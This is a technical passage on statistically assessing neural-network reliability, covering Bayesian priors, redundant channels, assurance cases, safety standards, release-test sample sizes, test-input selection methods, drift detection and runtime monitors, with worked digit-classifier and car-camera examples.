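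### Using what is known before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference formally combines such evidence with test results. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution describing what an assessor believes about $p$ before the test, and updates it with the results. An assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that common default priors can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. In the conservative version, the assessor states only part of a prior, such as "I am 90% confident that $p$ is at most $10^{-4}$", and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

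Let $\gamma$ be the prior confidence that $p \le \varepsilon$, and suppose the requirement is $p \le \theta$ with $\theta > \varepsilon$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\gamma$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $\theta$. After $n$ independent inputs without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is at least

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\gamma)(1-\theta)^n}.$$

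With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\theta = 10^{-3}$, this reaches 99% after 2,663 inputs. The zero-failure rule needs 4,603 for $\alpha = 0.01$, although its 99% describes the error rate of the test rather than a belief about one network. With a prior confidence of only 50%, the Bayesian calculation needs 5,103 inputs, more than the zero-failure rule, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the amount of testing.

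Even with this saving, the testing time grows in proportion to $1/\theta$, so very low rates remain a problem. An assessor with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most $10^{-9}$ per hour would need about 270 million failure-free hours to be 99% confident that it is at most $10^{-8}$.

The method helps more with claims about a limited period of future operation, especially if the assessor has some prior confidence that the system never fails. If that confidence is 90% and the system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next 1,000 hours is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. For the next 100 hours it is at most 0.4%, compared with 9%. This supports the gradual release that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which an operator begins under restrictions and relaxes them as the system runs longer without failing.

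A neural network can hardly be expected to be perfect. Zhao and colleagues divide its error into three parts: errors that no classifier could avoid because the correct label is uncertain, those due to the choice of network design, and those due to imperfect training. They hope that good development practice can give some confidence that the last two are zero. At present, there is no basis for that confidence in a large image classifier with known errors. An assessor can more easily defend a modest claim such as $p \le 10^{-4}$, provided that independent evidence supports it.

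The published theorems also require independent inputs, a fixed network and an unchanging operational profile. Retraining changes the network, and driving in a new country changes the profile. Zhao and colleagues list all of these limitations as open problems, though they cite research on changing failure probabilities and profiles. They also report a common view that dependence between inputs matters little when failures are very rare, but they want further conservative studies.

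### Do redundant networks fail independently?

If a single network can't be shown to be reliable enough, a designer can install several and let them vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each wrong on one input in a million. The system fails when at least two versions are wrong together. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

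per input, or about $10^{-8}$ per hour at one input a second. Nobody has to observe anything rarer than one failure in a million inputs to make this claim. Without independence, however, the only limit from the three separate figures is about $10^{-2}$ per hour.

Testing cannot close this gap. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, and coincident failures occur at $10^{-7}$ per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no coincident failure. Someone who then assumed that the versions failed independently would claim a rate of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which is hundreds of times too low.

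The same difficulty arises with the camera and radar. To support a 1% miss rate for the radar when the camera fails, a tester needs 299 camera failures in which the radar doesn't miss. Camera failures with a pedestrian in the path occur at a rate of 0.00024 per hour, so collecting 299 takes about 1.3 million hours of driving. Testing the combined system directly to support a rate of $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ failures per hour takes just as long. Engineers can save time by staging encounters with dummies, but only if the staged scenes contain the conditions that make the camera fail on real roads.

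In the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had separate teams write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Coincident failures were so much more common than independence predicts that the experimenters rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Others disputed the experiment's credibility, but Butler and Finelli report that further experiments confirmed the result. They point out that no experiment of this kind can confirm independence for very reliable systems, because coincident failures would be too rare to observe.

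One reason for coincident failures is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Suppose one image in 100 is foggy, and each of two networks fails on 10% of foggy images and on nothing else. Each network has $p = 0.001$, so independence predicts that both fail on one image in a million. Even if their errors are independent within the fog, they actually fail together on

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$$

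of all images, a hundred times as often. The second network is still useful, because both fail together only a tenth as often as one fails alone. Bloomfield and Rushby draw a similar distinction. They have little doubt that diversity improves reliability, but consider the size of the improvement very hard to quantify. Two networks that learned from the same photographs are likely to share more weaknesses than a camera and a radar, so multiplying their failure probabilities is especially hard to defend.

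A telecommunications specialist in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* recommends using one AI system to write code and another to write the guardrails that check it, just as developers don't test their own work. This is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's teams also worked separately, and their programs still did not fail independently.

There is a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming independent failures. Zhao and colleagues point to research on pairs in which one channel is simple enough that it may contain no fault at all. If A is the complex channel and B the simple one,

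$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect}).$$

Whether B contains a fault is fixed, so a foggy image cannot make a fault more likely. If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and the probability that B is imperfect is one in 1,000, multiplying the two shows that the pair fails on at most one demand in ten million. An assessor still has to justify both figures, and the same mistaken assumption about the task could make both too low. The formula also doesn't suit two large image networks, since neither is likely to be perfect.

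### Claims, evidence and remaining doubt

An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide a top-level claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step to be deductive, so that the smaller claims together prove the larger one. They call a reason for doubt a defeater, and the writers must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk before the case is finished.

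A fragment of the camera's case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network gets at most one frame in 10,000 wrong | 29,956 independent frames without an error, at 95% confidence | The test frames contain less rain than the roads where the car will drive |
| Errors shorter than half a second are harmless | Braking calculations and track tests | At motorway speed, three wrong frames may be too many |
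| The radar misses at most 1% of pedestrians when the camera fails | 299 staged encounters without a miss, at 95% confidence | Real camera failures occur in different weather |

Zhao and colleagues published the first outline of such a case that focuses on numerical claims for neural networks. Their top claim is that the network is sufficiently safe, and their main supporting claim is that $p$ lies below a required value. They base the prior on evidence from development, then use operational data to increase confidence in the supporting claim through conservative Bayesian inference. They discuss robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy separately, but leave these branches of the top-level argument undeveloped.

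Doubt about a claim can matter more than the number in it. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that $p \le 10^{-4}$ and knows nothing about $p$ if that claim is false. In the worst case, the network then always fails, so the assessor's probability of a failure on the next input is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-4} + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0101.$$

That is a hundred times the claimed limit. Lowering the limit to $10^{-6}$ at the same confidence hardly changes the result. The assessor has to reduce the 1% doubt or find evidence of how bad the network could be if the main claim is wrong.

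Bloomfield and Rushby criticize the safety frameworks of advanced AI developers, but much of their criticism also applies to network-level cases. They describe eight steps of critical-system engineering, from describing the environment and finding hazards to the final assurance case. By their account, accidents of modern aircraft have come from errors in the software's safety requirements, and none has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. For the camera, the corresponding mistake would be a wrong five-frame rule, which a better estimate of $p$ cannot correct.

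Zhao and colleagues' top claim, that a network is safe, is too narrow by this standard. They do say that the required value of $p$ should come from the larger system, and that doing this for redundant channels is an open problem. Dong and colleagues later used hazard studies and fault trees to add the system level.

Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that random testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and robustness checks provide very low confidence in AI systems. This criticism is too sweeping for random testing, since the 29,956 error-free frames support an exact claim about the distribution they came from. It is fair when someone infers from that claim, without further argument, that the system is safe on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby call for theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". Until these exist, they prefer architectures in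 which a simple, highly assured guard checks the network's behaviour.

### What standards and law require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sets the most explicit numbers. According to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011), it covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment, and it works by quantifying risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. The standard assigns each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, one of four safety integrity levels.

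| Integrity level | Function that seldom acts: probability of failure on demand | Function that acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

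At $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, the camera and radar together would fall in the range for SIL 1. These limits apply to the complete safety function, not to a network inside it. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures, but for software the standard mainly prescribes development and verification techniques, with stricter requirements at higher levels. An informative annex describes how failure-free operation can support a claim that existing software meets a given level, using the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule.

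ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks but doesn't set a required level of robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess properties such as the stability of an output over a range of inputs. A developer who follows both parts can still choose any radius and any permitted failure probability.

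For road vehicles, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than $10^{-8}$ random hardware failures per hour at its strictest level. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety process to AI components. It requires developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's and to support them with an assurance argument. It doesn't prescribe a maximum failure probability for a network, so the manufacturer has to derive and defend one wherever the argument depends on one.

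The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants should define the conditions in which the network will operate and provide quantified bounds on how much worse it may perform on new data than in development. The required reliability comes from the safety assessment of the aircraft, where the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The concept paper does not set a number for the network itself.

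Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding but sets no numerical threshold. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy level and the metrics used, though they can largely choose those metrics. They have no matching duty to declare a figure for robustness. The article mentions backup plans and redundancy as ways to achieve robustness, and requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

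These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Even then, Article 15 will not directly bind the maker of the car's camera, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws. Future rules under those laws are to take the Act's requirements into account.

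## Testing before release

A manufacturer that has derived a permitted failure probability for its network has to show before each release that the network meets it. The manufacturer tests this by counting failures among random inputs, whereas a strict robustness requirement would call for a search for a single adversarial example. Developers still have to search for failures so that they can repair them, but that search needs different inputs from the count.

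### Measuring failures and finding them

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses two terms from conventional software engineering. Operational testing counts failures on inputs that appear in the same proportions as they will in use, while debug testing searches for as many failures as possible.

The cost of labels usually limits testing before release. A noisy copy of a labelled image keeps the original's label, but somebody has to label each new image from the operating domain. Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to test a foreign supplier's network on its own MRI images. The hospital can easily scan local patients, but it may need a biopsy to confirm that an image shows a malignant tumour.

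*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing 50 to 200 inputs to label, in 30 settings with images, text and Android apps. The aims of finding failures and estimating the failure probability led to very different test sets. The best method for finding failures in classifiers was distance-based surprise adequacy, which picks inputs whose internal activations lie far from training examples of the predicted class and close to those of another class. It chose 125 inputs on average, of which about 105 were failures, compared with about 16 in a random sample. But the share of failures among these inputs differed from the true failure probability by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with 2 points for random samples.

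### A release test for one failure in a thousand

For $\theta = 0.001$ at 95% confidence, the shortest plan is 2,995 independent tests with no failure. A plan that allows one failure needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$(1-\theta)^n + n\,\theta\,(1-\theta)^{n-1} \le 0.05 ,$$

which is 4,742. Both plans give a network above the limit at most a 5% chance of passing. They differ in the developer's risk, which is the chance that a network within the limit fails the test. The table shows how often three good networks would pass.

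| Failures allowed | Tests | Passes if $p = 0.0005$ | Passes if $p = 0.0002$ | Passes if $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | about 29,000 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

To limit this risk, the developer should estimate $p$ during development and choose the plan accordingly. If $p$ is probably about 0.0001, the second plan's 1,747 extra labels reduce the developer's risk from 26% to 8%. If $p$ is closer to 0.0005, the developer needs either tens of thousands of labels or a better network.

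Extending a failed test weakens the guarantee, just as restarting it does. Suppose a tester starts with the shortest plan, continues to 4,742 tests if one failure appears, and still passes the network if there is no second failure. A network exactly at the limit then passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

A promise about one operating condition, such as fog or faint digits, needs its own test. If 10% of the digits are faint, the shortest plan includes only about 300 faint digits, enough to support a claim that the failure probability on them is at most 1%. To promise at most 0.1%, a developer needs to test 2,995 faint digits.

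### Weighted sampling

A highly accurate network classifies almost every input in a random sample correctly, so a developer can label thousands of inputs and learn little about what to repair. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) wanted a single test set that would both measure accuracy and contain many failures. Their method, DeepEST, starts with a large set of unlabelled inputs from the operating domain and gives each a weight that reflects how likely the network is to get it wrong. The weight can come from the network's confidence, surprise adequacy, or a combination of the two.

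The tester picks the first input at random. For each later pick, the method uses the weights with probability 0.8 and chooses uniformly at random otherwise, and it never picks the same input twice. If there are $N$ inputs in total and the method picks an input that had probability $q_k$ of being chosen at step $k$, that step gives the estimate

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(F_k + \frac{y_k}{q_k}\right),$$

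where $F_k$ is the number of failures found before this step and $y_k$ is 1 if the new input fails and 0 otherwise. The final estimate of the failure probability is the average over all steps.

Dividing by $q_k$ removes the bias, as the weights do in importance sampling. On average, $y_k/q_k$ equals the number of failures among the inputs not yet tested, provided each of them had some chance of being picked, which the uniformly random picks ensure. Suppose there are 10,000 images and the first 100 tests found 20 failures. If the next image had a probability of 0.004 of being picked, the step's estimate of the failure rate is 2.7% if the image fails and 0.2% if it passes.

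Guerriero and colleagues tested the method with 200 labels on five networks and repeated each test 30 times. The last two columns of the table give the number of random labels that would have produced an equally precise estimate. These numbers follow from the reported errors, because the squared error of a random sample is inversely proportional to its size.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combination | Equivalent random labels: confidence | Equivalent random labels: combination |
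|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 99.1% | 2 | 45 | 12 | 160 | 1,570 |
| LeNet5, digits | 98.7% | 3 | 65 | 24 | 130 | 3,360 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 38 | 106 | 71 | 130 | 560 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 13 | 85 | 25 | 30 | 100 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57 | 131 | 109 | 60 | 140 |

Weighting by confidence found the most failures on every network, but its estimates were less precise than those from 200 random labels. The combination needed fewer labels on three networks, far fewer on the digits, and more on the other two. Weighting by confidence reached the abstract's figure of 5 to 30 times as many failures on three of the five networks.

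Even the good results may make the method look better than it is. An image that the network misreads with high confidence can have almost no weight, so only a uniformly random pick will find it. With 10,000 images, its $q_k$ is about 0.00002, and finding it adds 2.5 percentage points to the final estimate. For a digit classifier with a 1% error rate, most test sets would contain no such image and give an estimate that is slightly too low, while a few would give one that is far too high. Thirty repetitions can easily include too few of those test sets to show how large the errors can be.

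### Sampling by internal features

Li and colleagues choose which inputs to label using the output of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its answer. They divide the range of each unit in this layer into 20 sections and look for a small sample spread across the sections in roughly the same proportions as the whole unlabelled set. They start with 30 random inputs, then draw 300 random groups of five and add the group that brings the sample's proportions closest to those of the whole set. They repeat this step until the labelling budget runs out. The estimated accuracy is the share of correct answers in the sample.

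In experiments with digits, steering angles and full-size photographs, the method needed 29% to 62% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. The reduction was smallest for a digit classifier with 98.7% accuracy, the case closest to a release test.

Later comparisons are less favourable. Guerriero and colleagues found the method about as precise as random sampling on four of their five networks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, its average error over all 30 settings was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for random sampling. A likely reason is that selecting the best of 300 groups gives the inputs unequal and unknown chances of entering the sample, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased. On the CIFAR-100 network, Guerriero and colleagues saw the estimate begin to diverge as the sample grew from 200 to 800.

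Li and colleagues also tried a simpler method that sorts inputs by the network's confidence. The most confident 80% form one group, and the rest form two groups of 10% each. The tester uses 20% of the labels on the large group and 40% on each small one, then weights the results by group size. On three well-trained digit classifiers, this saved between 62% and 80% of the labels.

They then trained three networks on data in which two digits had swapped labels, such as 0 and 8, so that the networks made many errors with high confidence. The same method now needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling. The arithmetic explains the size of the loss. If errors are equally common in all three groups, the variance relative to random sampling is

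$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25 .$$

The estimate remains unbiased because the tester still picks at random within each group. However, it is less precise when the network is confidently wrong, which is when an accurate test matters most.

### Replications

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated such comparisons on 17 language models that classify program code. The tasks were to recognise whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), to detect security vulnerabilities, and to find code that will be hard to maintain (technical debt). In clone detection with 200 labels, DeepEST guided by confidence found 76 failures, compared with 41 for random sampling. However, its typical error in estimating accuracy was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. Its error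 was also more than twice that of random sampling on the other two tasks.

The best estimates came from stratified designs that spread their groups evenly over the whole range of the score and sample at random within each. One of them, with confidence as the score, had typical errors of 1.9, 2.8 and 3.1 points on the three tasks, compared with 2.5, 3.4 and 3.4 for random sampling. To match random sampling's error, it would need roughly 42%, 32% and 17% fewer labels. It found hardly more failures than random sampling on any task. *DeepSample* (2024), a comparison of eight sampling techniques, had found a similar split on image networks, with some techniques better at estimation and others better at finding failures.

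Zhang and colleagues report a much larger error for DeepEST, 22.7 points on classification tasks, but they seem to have left out the correction for its weighted sampling. On one set of digits, an average of 38 of the 125 selected images (30%) failed, while the true share, estimated from random samples, was about 5%. This 25-point difference is close to the reported error of 25.6 points for that set, so they probably compared the uncorrected share with the true one. A team that uses weighted sampling can easily make the same mistake if it stores the test images without their selection probabilities.

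None of these methods shortens the release test. Suppose the network is confident about 90% of its inputs. A tester takes 1,000 of these and 1,995 of the others, and accepts the network if none fails. If the network's failure rate is at the limit of 0.001 but all its errors are on confident inputs, it passes with probability 33% instead of 5%. A zero-failure test protects against failures wherever they occur only if it samples every group at least in proportion to its share of use, so it needs at least 2,995 labels in total. Weighted sampling saves labels when the weights predict the failures, but a certificate can't depend on that prediction being correct.

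Weighted sampling is therefore best used during development, to compare candidate networks and collect failures for repair. The decision to release the chosen network should then be based on testing it with a random sample of new inputs.

### Finding failures worth repairing

A search can find thousands of failures that hardly affect the failure probability. In the earlier mix of neat, slanted and faint digits, almost all the errors come from the faint ones, so repairing the slanted ones would barely change the total. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* that most attack and coverage methods waste effort because they ignore how common an input is and often produce unnatural images.

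The method works at two levels, the first of which is choosing the images from which to start the search. A generative model compresses the training images into a few features and estimates how common each combination is. A second score, which the tester can compute without a full robustness test, predicts how fragile the network is around each image. The method gives priority to images that score high on both measures.

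It then looks for failures within distance $r$ of each chosen image. Huang and colleagues set $r$ so that images with different true labels are at least $2r$ apart, which keeps the correct label the same within that distance. A genetic algorithm, which needs only the network's outputs, repeatedly changes and recombines altered copies of the image. It alternates between making the network err and keeping the image natural.

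Huang and colleagues report that this method finds more natural-looking failures than other methods, and that training on them improves robustness across the input distribution more. However, they use the training data to estimate how common an image is, and that data may differ from the operational profile. Their overall score is a weighted accuracy on the adversarial examples found, so it depends on how well the search works and can't serve as a failure probability.

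Testers can also decide when a search is no longer worthwhile. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost $c$ of a label with the value $v$ of finding a fault, and stops labelling when the estimated rate of discovery falls below $c/v$. If a label costs 2 euros and finding a fault is worth 40, the search stops when fewer than one label in 20 reveals a fault. In the paper's experiments, the rule found 65% to 84% of the faults with 9% to 31% of the labelling budget. The undiscovered faults still count towards the failure probability, so stopping the search doesn't mean that the network is ready for release.

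Researchers disagree about how useful an individual failure is. Li and colleagues consider it hardly helpful for debugging, because nobody can trace it to a particular part of the network. Zhang and colleagues grouped failures with similar features into clusters and retrained networks on 85% of the failures in a cluster. This corrected an average of 67% to 87% of the cluster's remaining failures, but only 16% to 32% of those in other clusters. Similar failures therefore seem to share a cause that training can address, although the experiment covered only three clusters per dataset.

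Training on failures can also greatly reduce a network's accuracy. For one Android malware detector, surprise adequacy selected only inputs that the detector got wrong. Retraining it on these alone reduced its accuracy on the remaining inputs by 28 points, whereas retraining on a random selection raised it by 0.8 points. Developers should mix failures with ordinary training data and test the repaired network on inputs not used in the repair.

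### Neuron coverage

Testers of conventional programs often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. On three digit classifiers, the standard set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units. *DeepXplore* treats uncovered units as a sign of behaviour that ordinary tests leave unexamined.

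A few inputs can reach high coverage on some networks, so later criteria are stricter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes k-multisection coverage, which divides the range of each unit's values on the training data into $k$ sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts values outside that range.

Selecting inputs for neuron coverage can help to find failures, but the evidence is mixed. On steering-angle networks, the inputs that Zhang and colleagues selected this way contained 66 failures on average, compared with 38 in random samples. On classifiers, they contained about 9, compared with 16.

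A more basic defect of coverage as a measure of reliability is that it is calculated without the correct labels, so it is the same whether the network gets all the test inputs right or all of them wrong. Li and colleagues also point out that maximising coverage amounts to matching the distribution of inputs in use on the assumption that every section is equally common. When Zhang and colleagues used neuron coverage to choose inputs for the steering networks, the accuracy on those inputs was off by 20 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random samples. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its conclusion in the title. Developers can use coverage to look for untested behaviour, but 95% coverage is not a reason to release a network.

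### Testing the next version

When a network fails its release test, the developer will want to train it on the failures, but the old test set can then no longer be used to measure $p$. A network with a true failure probability of 0.002 might fail on six of 2,995 images, learn those six, and then pass the same test with no errors while failing just as often on new images. Old failures are still useful as a regression test, which checks that a known error has not returned, but the developer needs new data to decide whether to release the network.

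Recording the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random noise, lets another tester reproduce the result. But if the developer knows the seed while training, the network can adapt to that particular noise, so the tester should choose a new seed after the developer has fixed the weights. The record should also identify the versions of the network, the input distribution, the property function and the labels, since a change in any of them can change the measured failure probability.

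Most published evidence on what teams do concerns the stages after release. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations. Their teams recorded customer segments, domain constraints and outcome measures as well as technical signals. Teams could use the same segments in release tests to report failures by operating condition, but the study concerns running systems and does not show that teams test against a stated failure probability before release.

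Treating every retrained network as new, as Littlewood advises for repaired programs, would require a complete test for each version. A comparison with the old network can preserve part of the earlier evidence. The new network can only fail where the old one failed or where the old one was right and the new one is wrong, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + P(\text{old right, new wrong}).$$

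The two networks must give different answers in the second case, so the tester can run both on unlabelled inputs and label only the inputs where they disagree.

Suppose the old network passed 7,376 tests without a failure, which supports $p_{\text{old}} \le 0.05\%$ at 97.5% confidence. The tester runs both networks on 100,000 new images, and they disagree on 60. The tester labels those 60 and finds 12 that only the old network got right. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of such an image is 0.021%, also at 97.5% confidence. The new network's failure probability is then at most 0.071% with 95% confidence, and the tester needed 60 new labels instead of 2,995.

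This works only if both sets of images come from the distribution in the requirement and the new images were not used in the retraining. It also requires many labels if the retraining changes many answers. Networks that disagree on 1% of the images would require 1,000 labels. The bound also grows with every version. After a third retraining with similar results, it would exceed 0.1%, and the developer would have to run a complete release test again.

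## Monitoring in operation

A release test supports a claim only about the distribution its inputs came from. If the post office replaces its scanner after release, the classifier receives images from a different distribution, and the claim no longer covers them. The operator therefore has to keep checking whether the inputs still resemble those in the test and how often the network fails.

| Mechanism | Input | Output | Typical error |
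|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detection | A batch of recent inputs and a reference batch | An alarm if the two distributions differ | Alarms about harmless changes, misses rare harmful ones |
| Single-input monitor | One input, often with the network's answer or internal values | Accept the answer or use a fallback | Rejects correct answers, accepts confident errors |
| Failure-rate tracking | Answers whose true labels arrive later or for a sample | A bound on the current failure rate | Reacts late |

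### Drift detection

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting a change in image data. The best overall used the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. For the digit classifier, it works like this:

1. Run the network on 10,000 reference images and 1,000 recent ones, and record the ten class probabilities for each.
2. For each digit, compare the cumulative distributions of its probability in the two batches and find the largest gap between them. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
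3. Raise an alarm if any of the ten gaps is too large. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the Bonferroni correction leaves 0.005 for each digit, and the critical gap is about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{0.005}}\;\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 + 1{,}000}{10{,}000 \times 1{,}000}} = 0.057 .$$

If the share of 8s rises from 10% to 30%, the gap for that digit is about 0.2 and the test raises an alarm. With only 100 recent images, the critical gap is 0.17, and the test would miss the same change about a quarter of the time.

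In the experiments, this test detected 47% of the simulated changes using 100 images and 79% using 10,000. It detected light Gaussian noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

An alarm can go off when the network is not failing more often. When Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and evaluated it on photographs from the other, the shift test detected the change, but accuracy didn't fall. The test even detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the 6s slant differently. People can't reliably judge harm by eye either. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found that moving a digit sideways looked like the mildest of several distortions but harmed their network the most.

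The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is more dangerous. If fog appears on 1% of images and the network fails on all of them, its failure probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. But a change that affects 1% of images can widen the true gap by at most 0.01, and the critical gap is 0.024 even with 10,000 recent images. Passing this kind of drift test therefore doesn't confirm that a certificate for $\theta = 0.001$ still holds.

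Failures can also rise while the inputs stay the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which only the labels change, so no test on the inputs can detect the change. In medicine, this could happen if a new disease caused the same symptoms as an old one.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to raise alarms only about harmful changes. D3M draws many plausible variants of the network's last layer and finds the one whose answers differ most often from the network's own. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than on nearly all reference batches.

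On a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set, where networks are less accurate, D3M detected the deterioration from 50 images 74% of the time. Black-box shift detection, the family that includes the test above, detected it 12% of the time, which is hardly better than chance given the permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. A rival method, Detectron, reached 83%, but it needs the training data during operation. On hospital records from after 2018, where accuracy barely changed, D3M raised few alarms. Its detection rate varied widely between runs on a small heart-disease dataset. It also can't detect a change that affects only the labels.

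### Monitors for single inputs

A runtime monitor decides for each input whether the system should use the network's answer. If not, a fallback takes over, such as a clerk who reads the digit or a controller that slows the car.

The simplest monitor rejects an answer when its class probability is below a threshold, such as 0.95. It misses every error the network makes with high confidence.

Out-of-distribution detectors reject inputs that differ too much from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting wrong answers, and that a monitor should be judged by the wrong answers it rejects. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites evidence that, by this standard, most such detectors miss many failures and raise many false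 alarms.

Many out-of-distribution detectors identify unfamiliar inputs poorly. A handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 makes the network uncertain, so a detector that relies on uncertainty may flag it as unfamiliar even if the training data contain many like it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger models and more data don't remove this kind of error. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) instead presents a way to predict whether a car's future path will violate a safety requirement, such as avoiding obstacles, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

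An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that estimates a network's probability of failure from conditions such as rain, blur or low light. It doesn't depend on the network's confidence, but it can only account for the conditions its designers included.

Conformal methods use labelled images to choose a cut-off, then return the set of labels whose probability exceeds it. On new images from the same distribution, the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The monitor sends an image to the fallback unless its set contains exactly one label. This guarantee doesn't limit the share of errors that the monitor misses. If a classifier is right 99.9% of the time, sets containing only its own answer already meet a 99% target, so the monitor might not flag any errors. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) applies such calibration to robot navigation, to limit the probability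 that at any time during a run in a new environment the robot marks an obstacle's location as free space.

A monitor can also run the network on several noisy copies of the input and reject the answer if their labels differ. Twenty runs take 60 milliseconds at 3 milliseconds each. If all twenty labels match, this shows only that the local failure probability is below 14%, at 95% confidence. An image will also pass if the network gives every copy the same wrong label.

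### The monitor's effect on failures and traffic

Suppose the network's failure probability is $p = 0.001$, and a monitor catches a share $d = 90\%$ of the failures and wrongly flags a share $f = 2\%$ of the correct answers. The probabilities of an undetected failure and of an alarm are

$$p(1-d) = 0.0001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad dp + f(1-p) = 0.0209 .$$

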